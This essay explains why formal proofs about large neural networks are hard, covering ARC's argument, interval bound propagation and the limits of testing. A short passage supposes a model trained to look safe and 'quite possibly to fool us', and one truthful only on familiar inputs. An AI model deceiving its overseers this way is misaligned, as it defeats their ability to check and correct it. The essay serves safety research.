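# Why provable guarantees for large neural networks may be unworkable, and why a lack of structure is hard to prove

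## What would a provable guarantee about a neural network be?

A provable guarantee about a neural network is a statement about the network's behaviour that follows by logic from the numbers inside it and from a stated set, or distribution, of inputs. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that programs do what their authors intended. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces it to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. According to *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), Pulina and Tacchella published the earliest automated proofs about neural networks in 2010, for networks of a few tens of artificial neurons. The networks behind today's chatbots are vastly larger, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an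 organisation that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human intent, doubts that such proofs will ever be possible for them. Jacob Hilton set out ARC's reasons in June 2024 in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

### A function whose every number is known

A neural network is a function that turns numbers into other numbers. Albarghouthi's smallest example takes a number x, computes 2x + 1, and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative, so that f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). An input of 3 gives 7, and an input of −4 gives 0. The constants 2 and 1 are the network's weights, although specialists call the added constant a bias. The step that replaces negative values with 0 is an activation function called ReLU.

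Larger networks do the same thing with long lists of numbers, in layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of weights, adds constants, applies the activation function to every entry and hands the new list to the next layer. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, write one layer as

y⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(W⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ y⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + B⁽ⁱ⁾),

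where W and B hold the weights, σ is the activation function and y⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list that comes out of layer i. The entries of these lists are the network's activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay the same. Transformers, the networks that underlie language models, have an extra step in which different positions in a text exchange information, but they too are a fixed sequence of arithmetic. A chatbot's replies vary because the network outputs a probability for each possible next word and a separate program then picks one at random.

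A training procedure, rather than a person, chooses the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs score well on a large set of examples. The developer can then read every number in the function. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose developers release the trained weights for anyone to read, from closed models, which outsiders can only query. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, is an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters, by the count in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026).

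So all the premises of a proof are available, which isn't true of a brain or an economy, but we don't understand why the arithmetic produces the behaviour it does. Paul Christiano, who came back to lead ARC in 2026, describes a current language model in *Returning to ARC* as "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic".

### What the guarantee would state

Turing could prove his program correct because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Nobody has such a definition of recognising a cat or translating well from English to Hindi, and Albarghouthi points out that this is why people train networks for these tasks. Verification therefore aims at narrower properties that someone can write down.

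A general form for such properties comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Take a network M, a probability distribution D over inputs, and a rule that gives each output a score. The theorem to prove is then

E[score of M(x)] ≥ b, with x drawn from D.

This means that the expected score over the distribution is at least b. If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is the network's accuracy, and b = 0.95 means that the network is right at least 95% of the time. For safety, the score should be 1 for a harmless output and 0 for a catastrophic one. That requires a precise definition of "catastrophic", which nobody has. Albarghouthi and others in the field think that specifying the right property is harder than verifying it. ARC's objection is separate and would apply even if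 we had a perfect scoring rule.

A guarantee of this form concerns an average, so it allows some failures. If accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 99.9%, one answer in a thousand can still be wrong, and the guarantee doesn't identify which inputs produce the wrong answers. A guarantee over all inputs is much stronger. Albarghouthi describes one for a network that steers an aircraft away from collisions. Whenever the other aircraft is slow and more than 55,947 feet away, and one's own aircraft is fast, the network's score for "do nothing" stays below 1,500 (a low score favours an action). This holds for every combination of distances, speeds and angles in the stated region. If there are finitely many possible inputs, D gives each of them a nonzero probability, and scores are 0 or 1, then a guarantee over all inputs is the case b = 1.

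Most published verification work proves something more modest than either, namely that the network's answer is stable in a small neighbourhood of one input. Take a picture of a handwritten 7, made of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The property, called local robustness, is that any picture whose pixels all lie within 0.1 of the original's gets the same label. This is useful against someone who tampers with that picture, but it does not cover pictures outside that range, so *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) rejects it as a measure of the robustness of a whole network. The global version requires that for any two inputs at most ε apart, anywhere in the input space, the outputs differ by at most δ. Proving this requires reasoning about two runs of the network at once, and in 2026 Fukuda and colleagues describe the problem as still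 much underexplored.

This distinction matters when reading about "verified" networks. ARC wants assurance that a network will not behave dangerously in situations nobody foresaw, and a collection of local guarantees around known inputs does not provide that.

### Two proofs that need no insight

Someone who understands nothing about a network can still prove a lower bound b on its accuracy in two ways. The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers. Its bound is tight, since b equals the true accuracy. The trivial proof sets b to 0%, since no accuracy can be lower. It takes no work, but its bound is vacuous because it holds for every network.

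The interesting proofs lie between these two. Gross and colleagues place a proof on the scale by measuring its length and its tightness. Length is the amount of computation needed to check the proof, counted in arithmetic operations, and tightness is b divided by the true accuracy. They count only the calculation on the particular weights, because it is so much longer than the general reasoning, which may fill a few pages.

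Brute force works when there are few possible inputs. The small transformer in their experiment picks the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, so it has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and a computer can run them all. A language model has far too many. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10⁵³ prompts of just ten tokens. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need roughly 10³⁵ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Even the small neighbourhood of one handwritten 7 contains more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ pictures, at 256 shades of grey per pixel.

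However, a proof doesn't have to check inputs one at a time. For the earlier function f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), if x is any number from 0 to 1, then 2x + 1 is between 1 and 3, so f(x) equals 2x + 1 and is never more than 3. This short argument covers infinitely many inputs, and the function reaches the bound at x = 1.

Shorter proofs about a trained network usually give looser bounds, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network has a million possible inputs and fails on 100 of them. Testing every input takes a million runs and proves an accuracy of 99.99%. Now suppose someone understands the network well enough to sort the inputs into 1,000 groups of 1,000 and show which member of each group is the hardest. If the network gets the hardest one right, it gets the whole group right. If it fails there, the other 999 remain untested and must be counted as failures too. This proof takes only 1,000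 runs, but if the 100 failures are spread over 40 groups, the proved accuracy drops to 96%. With ten groups of 100,000, the proof takes only ten runs, but a single failure in each group lowers the bound to 0%, which is trivially true of any network.

The saving in this example depends on knowing which inputs are hardest. Gross and colleagues learned this through mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights and activations how it computes its outputs. The same approach is attractive for large networks, because understanding their internals well enough might make proofs that are both short and tight possible, even where brute force is infeasible.

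### What ARC claimed in June 2024

ARC considered that programme and gave up on it, concluding that "provable guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal". It considers it unrealistic to hope that better understanding will make them possible, "because the notion of proof is too strict". On this argument, a proof has to cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each interaction enters the proof as an error term, a difference between the real network and the simplified description of it. The proof must allow for the worst case of every error term, which loosens the bound.

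This is a judgement about where research can lead. ARC did not prove that such guarantees are impossible, and it gave no numbers for "large" or "long-term", which makes the claim hard to refute outright.

The claim is also limited in scope. ARC accepts that people can prove things about small networks; it funded the work of Gross and colleagues, who did so, and called the result a useful springboard. The claim does not cover guarantees about small neighbourhoods of single inputs, and it leaves open other kinds of assurance. ARC's alternative is the heuristic explanation, an estimate that assumes the parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation. ARC hopes to use such estimates for much the same purposes as proofs. Developers can also go on testing their models.

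### Why testing is not enough

Developers now judge models by testing them, which works for common failures, but rare ones take many more tests to detect. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will receive, and a tester draws N of those inputs independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/N. If the true failure rate were higher than that, all N tests would pass less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore treat 3/N as the 95% upper limit on the failure rate when no failure has occurred. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero.

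A million clean tests thus leave open a failure rate of three in a million. The expected number of failures is roughly the failure rate times the number of uses, an approximation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to language models by assuming that uses are independent. At three in a million, a billion uses would produce about 3,000 failures. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The true failure rate may be far lower, even zero, but a million tests cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one failure per billion uses would take three billion clean tests.

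Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same mathematics partly to defend testing. A test of 299 prompts with no harmful response is enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% or higher at 95% confidence, so a public test set such as AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough for harms that common. For rare and catastrophic harms, Kaur finds current test sets too small by several orders of magnitude.

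Testers can learn more from each test than they would by only counting failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each test prompt, even when the actual answer was harmless, and extrapolated from the ten riskiest prompts. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are still extrapolations and can be wrong.

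All of these figures assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. If they do not, the figures do not apply to the inputs in use, however many tests the model has passed. Christiano worries that, without knowing why a network works, people cannot tell which changes in its inputs will stop it working. A model might tell the truth only when its input resembles its training data, and it would then pass millions more tests on inputs of that kind. A proved average over D has the same limitation, because it too concerns only D. Covering the prompts that nobody thought to try requires a guarantee over all inputs.

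## Why must a proof cover interactions that play no part in the behaviour?

A guarantee over all inputs is false if a single input breaks it. Even if no such input exists, a proof of the guarantee fails if its reasoning leaves open any way for the conclusion to be wrong. Someone who has tested a million inputs can add that nothing else in the network looks likely to cause trouble. That is some evidence for the guarantee, but it cannot serve as a step in a proof.

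The central step of ARC's argument is that a proof must cover even incidental interactions, which have little to do with the behaviour in question. These usually far outnumber the important interactions in a large network. But a proof can't assume that an interaction is incidental, because that depends on what the interaction does. To leave one out, the prover must first put a bound on it that shows it is too weak to change the answer.

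### The curve detector and its possible opposite

ARC's example comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in one of its early layers that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. These "late" curve detectors get most of their input from simpler "early" ones in the layer before. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image, connects an early detector to a late one. When the two have the same orientation, the large positive weights trace a curve, so the late detector adds up evidence for small pieces of curve along the larger one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights there, which lower the late detector's activation.

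The evidence for this account is good. When a computer adjusts an image to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, curves appear in the image. Olah and colleagues also built a replacement circuit, setting all its weights by hand to follow their explanation, and it behaved much like the original.

ARC points out that analysing this circuit alone is not enough to prove that the late detector fires whenever the early detector finds a curve. Another neuron in the earlier layer might fire whenever the early detector does, and connect to the late detector through the same grid with the signs reversed. ARC calls this an "anti-early curve detector". The two contributions would add up to zero and the late detector would not respond to the curve, even though every weight in the circuit would be as Olah and colleagues describe it. ARC considers it reasonable to assume that there is no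 such neuron if nobody has pointed one out, but a proof has to rule it out.

The obvious way to do so is to check all the weights into the late detector for negative ones along the curve. The weights from the early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative. They have no effect if those detectors are inactive whenever a curve of the right orientation is present, but the weights alone don't show whether this is the case. To find out, the prover needs to know which neurons are active together.

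The canceller also needn't be a single neuron. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 spreads its car detector over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. It could in principle spread an anti-curve detector the same way, with a small weight from each neuron. They mention a "long tail of smaller connections" into the curve detectors, and many small weights whose role they don't understand. They accept that the curve detectors may, in rare cases, fire for something other than a curve. Their grid also simplifies the network by combining two successive steps and leaving out a ReLU between them. These omissions don't undermine their account as science, but a proof would need a bound for each one.

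Later work has found more structure in how the network represents curves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few features, and found detectors for orientations that no known neuron covered. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) then argued that the neurons and the autoencoder's features are both fragments of one continuous representation of orientation. These findings add to the earlier account of curves without contradicting it. But if researchers can still learn this much about neurons that are probably the best studied in the network, it seems unwise to assume that the unexplained remainder has no structure.

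### A neuron with a thousand inputs

Small weights matter because there are so many of them. Take an invented late detector with 1,000 inputs. The early detector contributes +1.0 when it is fully active. The other 999 neurons have weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and activations between 0 and 1, so the total is

1.0 + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉₉₉a₉₉₉,

where each w is a weight and each a an activation. The late detector fires if the total is above zero, and the claim to prove is that it always fires when the early detector is fully active.

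If the prover uses only the sizes of the weights, it must allow for all 999 being negative and all their neurons being fully active. These neurons could then contribute −9.99, for a total of −8.99, and the proof fails. Suppose the prover also uses the signs, and 500 weights are negative and 499 positive. In the worst case, the 500 neurons with negative weights are fully active and the other 499 are silent, which contributes −5.00 and gives a total of −4.00. This is an improvement, but the proof still fails because the total could be negative.

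In the typical case, the contributions mostly cancel. If each sign is a coin toss and each activation is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the sum of the contributions has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √(999/3), or about 0.2. If the signs are instead fixed, with 500 of one sign and 499 of the other, the standard deviation is about 0.09. Either way, the total stays close to 1 and the late detector fires.

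If 100 of the 500 negative neurons were fully active while the positive ones were silent, they would cancel the early detector exactly. Each would contribute only a hundredth as much as the detector, so a researcher who listed the strongest connections would not notice any of them.

To close the gap between −5 and 0.2, the prover needs facts about which neurons are active together. Suppose someone could show that, on inputs where the early detector is fully active, the other 999 activations are independent of one another and evenly spread. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent quantities, would then imply that cancellation happens on fewer than three in a billion of those inputs. But independence is a claim about all 999 neurons at once, and it is generally false in a real network because they all respond to the same image.

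A weaker claim would be that no two of the neurons are correlated, but proving it means checking almost 500,000 pairs. Even if every pair passes, Chebyshev's inequality, the standard tool here, proves only that cancellation happens on fewer than 1% of the inputs. A hundred neurons can be uncorrelated pair by pair and still occasionally all fire together. Testing can miss rare failures, so a bound of 1% is a weak safety guarantee.

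Each of the 999 activations is computed from a weighted sum over the previous layer, with its own few strong inputs and long tail of weak ones. To prove such a fact, for example that a hundred particular neurons never fire together, the prover has to bound those sums too, and so on back to the pixels, where the prover has to specify which images the guarantee covers. For a single image, a computer can simply run the network and add up the thousand products, but a proof is difficult because one argument has to cover many images.

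In an image network, it seems to me so unlikely that a hundred weak connections would combine to change the behaviour that worrying about it is pedantic in practice. A proof still has to account for the possibility.

The case is weaker for a model whose training might have rewarded it for merely looking safe. A researcher at ARC noted in 2026 that training has heavily optimised a model's weights to look good to people, "and quite possibly to fool us", so nobody can assume that the signs are as random as coin flips. The same researcher argues that inspecting neurons one at a time wouldn't rule out deception, even if no single neuron can be deceptive, because deception would lie in how the neurons interact.

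### Setting the unexplained parts to their worst values

Ablation is a standard way for interpretability researchers to check whether part of a network matters. They overwrite that part's activations and see what changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares this to studies of brain damage, in which scientists infer what a region does from what a patient can no longer do. Researchers commonly replace the activations with zeros, with their averages over a set of inputs, or with their values on another input, which is called resampling.

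In the invented example, zero ablation of the 999 neurons leaves a total of 1.0. Mean ablation sets each activation to 0.5 and gives 0.995. Resampling usually gives between 0.8 and 1.2 if the activations are unrelated. All three results suggest that the early detector alone explains why the late one fires.

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation". It sets the unexplained parts to the values that hurt the network's performance most, which in the example gives −4.0. If the network still gives the right answer, the unexplained parts can't change it, and the explanation has become a proof. Ordinary ablations check one replacement, or a sample of them, so they provide evidence but rule nothing out. When Gross and colleagues zeroed one component of their small transformer, its average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The component evidently did nothing useful, yet their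 proofs still had to allow for the most harm it could do.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) goes to the other extreme and measures how well the model could do without a component, given the best possible replacement. A replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes information that later layers need, and it can feed them misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. To measure a component's importance, researchers should keep spoofing to a minimum, but a prover has to assume the most damaging spoofing that the known facts allow.

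In practice, the assumed worst case is often worse than anything the network can do. Finding the true worst case may require checking every input, so Gross and colleagues bound some parts separately. Suppose one part of a network contributes +5 on bright images and −5 on dark ones, while another does the reverse. Their sum is always zero. A proof that bounds each part separately gets a lower bound of −5 for each, or −10 in total, which could only occur if the image were both bright and dark. A prover who knows that both parts depend on brightness can bound them together and get the correct total of zero, but this again requires knowing how the parts interact.

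Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how often the worst case matters in small image networks. They first searched for circuits in the usual way, removing neurons or filters for as long as the output stayed close to the original under zero or mean ablation. Then they used a verification program to check whether each circuit's output would stay close for every set of values that the removed parts could take over a continuous range of inputs. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits passed, depending on the dataset and the type of ablation.

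A large share of explanations that pass the ordinary check fail this test, so they could not serve as steps in a proof. A failure doesn't mean that the original network would make a mistake, because the test runs the circuit on one image while the removed parts take values from another, a combination that never occurs in normal use.

In the same experiment, when Hadad and colleagues applied the worst-case test during the search itself, every circuit passed, and the circuits were about as large as before. For handwritten digits they were slightly smaller, averaging 17 neurons, compared with 20 under zero ablation. So covering the worst case doesn't always require a much larger circuit, at least in small networks and near known inputs. But on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the search took about an hour and a half per circuit instead of a fraction of a second. The researchers also acknowledge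 that current verification tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

### Counting the terms

With more than one layer, the unexplained parts also interact with each other. Leave out the activation functions for a moment, so that each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights, or matrix. Write each matrix as a simple part S, which someone understands, plus an error E, which is everything else. For two layers,

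(S₂ + E₂)(S₁ + E₁) = S₂S₁ + S₂E₁ + E₂S₁ + E₂E₁.

In the curve example, S₁ would be the understood computation of the early detectors and S₂ would be the curve-shaped grids of weights. The published explanation is then S₂S₁. The term S₂E₁ covers poorly understood influences on the early detectors, which the strong weights pass on. E₂S₁ covers well-understood neurons that reach the late detector through the long tail of small weights, and E₂E₁ covers influences that nobody understands at either step. An anti-early curve detector could be in either E₂S₁ or E₂E₁.

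Each further layer doubles the number of products, because every existing product can continue through either the new layer's simple part or its error. With L matrices there are 2ᴸ products, and all but one contain an error. That is 15 of 16 products for four matrices, and about 10³⁰ products for a hundred. A prover doesn't have to list them, since a short formula can bound their sum, but the formula assumes that their effects all add up in the same harmful direction. The size of the bound depends on the size of the errors and the depth of the network. Activation functions add a further complication, because an error in one layer can switch a neuron in the next on or off.

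The count overstates the difficulty in one respect. The numbers in the error terms are all known, and some products that contain errors take little work to compute exactly. Gross and colleagues used this on a product of four matrices in their transformer. They split two of the matrices into three pieces and the other two into two, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 products. Each matrix had one leftover piece, and every other piece had rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Multiplying anything by a rank-one matrix gives a matrix of rank at most one, which is easy to compute, so they could calculate 35 of the 36 products exactly, including many that contained leftovers. Computing the last one, the product of all four leftovers, exactly would have required multiplying out the full matrices, which the shorter proof was supposed to avoid.

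## How do small errors add up to a useless bound?

When an error term would take too much computation to find exactly, a prover has to bound it, usually one layer at a time. The prover starts with a range for each input, uses those to work out a range for every neuron in the first layer, and repeats this for each layer through to the output. Each step is valid, and many are exact on their own, but the ranges usually grow much faster than the values inside them.

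### What an interval leaves out

Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to do this, replaces each number with its lowest and highest possible values. It computes the lowest value of a difference as the lowest value of the first term minus the highest value of the second. If x is between −1 and 1, x − x is always 0, but its computed interval runs from −1 − 1 = −2 to 1 − (−1) = 2. Because the method keeps only the end points, it treats the two terms as unrelated numbers, for which −2 to 2 would be correct.

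The same loss occurs in a network whenever two neurons depend on the same inputs, which is nearly always. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule for computing ranges through a layer. Each range has a centre c and a radius r, which is half its width. A linear layer with weights W and added constants b gives a new centre Wc + b and a new radius |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two end points gives the new range. For a single neuron, both rules are exact as long as its inputs can vary independently. But the inputs to the second layer are neurons of the first, which vary together, so the bound loosens.

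An invented network has one input x between −1 and 1. The first layer computes g = ReLU(x + 1) and h = ReLU(x). The second layer computes p = ReLU(g − h) and q = ReLU(1 − g + h), and the output is p + q.

| Quantity | True range | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| g | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| h | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| g − h | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| p | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| q | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| p + q | always 1 | 0 to 4 |

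The intervals for g and h are exact, but the interval for g − h is too wide because it allows g to be 2 while h is 0. g reaches 2 only at x = 1, where h is 1. ReLU then narrows the interval by cutting off the impossible negative values. The last step widens it again, because the intervals allow p and q to both be 2, even though q always equals 1 − p. The true range has shrunk from a width of 2 to a single value, but the interval has grown to a width of 4, so it can't be used to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

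A loose bound can leave a true safety property unproven. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a small network scores two classes and picks the first whenever the second score minus the first is below zero. The true maximum of this difference over the region is −0.3, so the network correctly picks the first class everywhere in it. But interval analysis gives an upper bound of 0.6, which is above zero and therefore can't prove that the network is right.

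### A box around a turning square

The separate ranges of several neurons together form a box. The true set of values usually fills only part of the box, but the next layer receives all of it. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong, using a classic example from interval analysis. The state of a system is a pair of numbers. Each step turns the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it to about 85% of its length, and adds an input of size at most ε. Because of the shrinking, the state can never be longer than about 4.7ε.

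A square that turns by 45 degrees needs a new box √2 times as wide as its old one. Even with the shrinking, each turn multiplies the width by 0.85 × √2, or about 1.2. The next step turns the whole new box, including corners that the state can never reach, so the error compounds. After t steps the radius of the box is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which is about 93ε after 20 steps and 200 million ε after 100. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect.

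If the prover uses a disk instead of a box, the problem disappears because turning a disk doesn't change it. The radius then always stays below 4.7ε. Xie and Alanwar also prove that boxes are good enough for some networks. In Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, each step multiplies every number in the state by a factor that is never negative. If the prover already has ranges for these factors and for what each step adds, using boxes adds no further looseness from step to step. So the prover can avoid the explosion when someone knows what a layer does and can choose a shape to suit it, but we don't have that knowledge for an arbitrary trained layer.

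### Twenty random layers

A larger example separates the error growth that a bad input can cause from the growth that the method of calculating the bound adds. The network has 20 linear layers and no activation functions. Each layer has n inputs and n outputs, where n is large, and every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The error entering the first layer is a list of n numbers whose squares add up to 1, so its length is 1. How long can the error be when it leaves the last layer?

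A typical error stays about the same length from layer to layer. If it starts with length 1, each of a layer's n outputs is a sum of n small random terms with a total variance of 1/n, so the squares of the outputs again add up to about 1. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the length after 20 layers is typically within about 10% of its starting value.

A proof has to cover the worst possible error. A single wide random layer can stretch some vectors to about twice their length, but none much further. A prover who bounds each of 20 layers separately multiplies these worst cases together, which gives a bound of 2²⁰, or about a million, on how much an error can grow.

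The true worst case for L layers, in the limit of very wide layers, is

√( (L + 1)ᴸ⁺¹ / Lᴸ ).

For one layer, the worst case is √4 = 2, as it should be. For 20 layers, it is √(21 × 1.05²⁰) ≈ √55.7, or about 7.5.

*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) gives this formula for random linear networks and notes that its square approaches e × L for large L, where e is about 2.718. (The paper also says that the worst case itself grows linearly with depth, but by its formula the square does.) Two works from outside machine learning, *Generating random density matrices* (2010), from quantum physics, and *Products of Independent Gaussian Random Matrices* (2015), give the same expression as the upper limit of the Fuss–Catalan distribution, which describes the squared stretch factors of a product of large random matrices.

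The true figure is so much smaller than a million because each layer stretches only certain directions by nearly 2. When the first layer doubles a unit vector, the second layer's weights are independent of the direction of the result. The second layer therefore leaves its length at about 2, as it would for a typical vector, and the length is still about 2 after the twentieth layer. Even the worst vector for the whole stack gains only about 10.6% per layer on average, and this rate falls towards zero as the stack gets deeper. With 100 layers, the true worst case is only about 16.5, while the multiplied bound is about 10³⁰.

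The million is therefore the product of 7.5 and about 140,000. Any guarantee over all inputs must include the factor of 7.5, because an input that bad exists. The factor of 140,000 comes from assuming that each layer's worst direction feeds into the worst direction of the next, not from any bad input.

Intervals give even looser bounds than lengths here. For linear layers, Mao and colleagues prove that the smallest correct box has radius |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε, while the layer-by-layer box has radius |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε. The only difference is the order of operations. Multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values lets positive and negative terms cancel, while taking absolute values first makes all the terms add up. For two random layers with 500 neurons between them, the interval is on average about 18 times too wide. The excess grows at least exponentially with depth, and for 20 layers of 500 neurons,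 their theorem implies that the interval is at least three trillion times too wide.

Something similar happens in real transformers. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 145 million parameters while limiting how far each layer could stretch its input. A Lipschitz bound of K means that changing the input changes the output by at most K times as much. A model with a bound below 10 predicted 21% of next tokens correctly. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, they had to loosen the limits until the bound for the whole network reached 10²⁶⁴. Yet when they ran that network on 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160. This test doesn't show the true worst case, because one batch of text might contain nothing close to it and the size of an activation doesn't measure its sensitivity to the input. But a guarantee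 that lets the output change by 10²⁶⁴ times as much as the input is useless in practice.

### Why linear layers are easier than ReLU layers

If the layers are purely linear, the prover can avoid this problem. Twenty linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single one, so the prover can multiply the 20 matrices together and then find the largest stretch of the product. With 1,000 neurons per layer, this takes about 19 billion multiplications, which is little work for a modern computer. The answer is close to 7.5, and it is exact for those particular matrices without assuming they are random. This works for the same reason as simplifying x − x to 0 before putting in the intervals.

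ReLUs between layers prevent this because which neurons they switch off depends on the input. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is linear and the prover can multiply its layers into a single matrix, but another input may produce a different pattern and therefore a different matrix. Twenty layers of 1,000 ReLUs have 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰²⁰, conceivable patterns. Many of them never occur, but finding out which ones do is also a hard problem. Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing a network's exact worst-case sensitivity is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

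The difficulty is much smaller near a single input. Mao and colleagues report that for the small changes to an image that researchers usually study, only about 1% of the neurons can switch between on and off, so the prover can treat the rest as linear. This helps explain why guarantees about small neighbourhoods are much more common than guarantees about all inputs.

ReLUs can also make unrelated directions overlap. The overlap of two random directions is a sum of n products, one per neuron, about half of them positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. In 1,000 dimensions the overlap is typically about 0.03, where 1 would mean that the directions coincide. If the ReLUs switch off exactly those neurons whose products are negative, the remaining products add up to about 1/π, or 0.32, however wide the layer is. This would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but a prover who doesn't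 know which patterns of active neurons can occur has to allow for it at every layer.

Virmaux and Scaman tried to account for this. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), they multiplied the layers' separate worst cases, then corrected the product for how well the strongest directions of neighbouring layers can line up. The correction lowered the bound by up to a factor of 8. It helps most when each layer has one direction that it stretches much more than any other. A random layer stretches many directions by a factor of nearly 2, so excluding one of them lowers the bound only slightly. For well-known image networks such as AlexNet, the corrected bounds were still extremely large, and Virmaux and Scaman left open whether the true values were much smaller.

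ReLUs could in principle line up the worst directions of a random network's layers, but they almost never do. Pennington and colleagues use weights with variance 2/n, which makes up for the half of the neurons that ReLU silences. Their analysis implies that near a typical input, 20 such layers stretch the worst small error by a factor of about 10, whereas multiplying the layers' separate worst cases gives about a billion. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) covers all inputs at once, for wide networks with a single output and no added constants. It shows that their worst-case sensitivity grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the depth, up to a constant factor. At that rate, going from 20 layers to 400 would raise it by about 40%.

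### What intervals can and cannot certify

Nobody built the networks in these examples with a proof in mind, but a better choice of network cannot always make interval bounds exact. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that this is impossible even for a tiny task with three points on a line. The network's output has to be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2, and it has to keep the same sign at every input less than 1 away from each point.

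A simple network does this:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1 minus the size of x. For x between −a and a, the true output is never below 1 − a, so it is positive for every a below 1. In interval arithmetic each ReLU can be as large as a, and the lower bound is 1 − 2a. The proof therefore works only for a below 0.5, because the intervals allow x to be a and −a at once.

A different network may do better than 0.5, but no ReLU network of any size or shape allows an interval proof for every distance below 1. Because the network is continuous, it must output exactly 0 at both −1 and 1 to meet the requirement. Mirman and colleagues show that if a network has the same output at two points, the interval bound for some interval strictly between them contains that output. So on some interval strictly between −1 and 1, the true output is always positive but the interval bound includes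 0.

For networks with one hidden layer, the limit is stricter. If points with alternating labels are 2 apart and the guarantee must cover a distance α around each, no such network can have an interval proof for 2/α + 5 (rounded up) or more points. At α = 0.5, that means nine or more points. This limit applies only to interval proofs, since some network with one hidden layer always classifies the points correctly at every distance below 1.

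These theorems rule out exact interval bounds but not useful ones. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier result that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are as close to the function's true range as desired. In the three-point task, a large enough network could therefore have an interval proof up to a distance of 0.99. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to most common activation functions, but also shows that constructing such a network is, in general, computationally hard.

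More careful methods also have limits. Convex relaxations can use sloping lines instead of fixed end points, and so retain some of the relations between neurons. But Baader and colleagues showed that if such a method treats each ReLU separately, no finite network can represent even the larger of two numbers in a way that gives exact bounds on every box of inputs. Methods that consider several neurons together can do better, and so can splitting the inputs into cases. In the three-point example, treating negative and positive x separately makes the intervals exact. However, the number of cases can double with every neuron that needs splitting.

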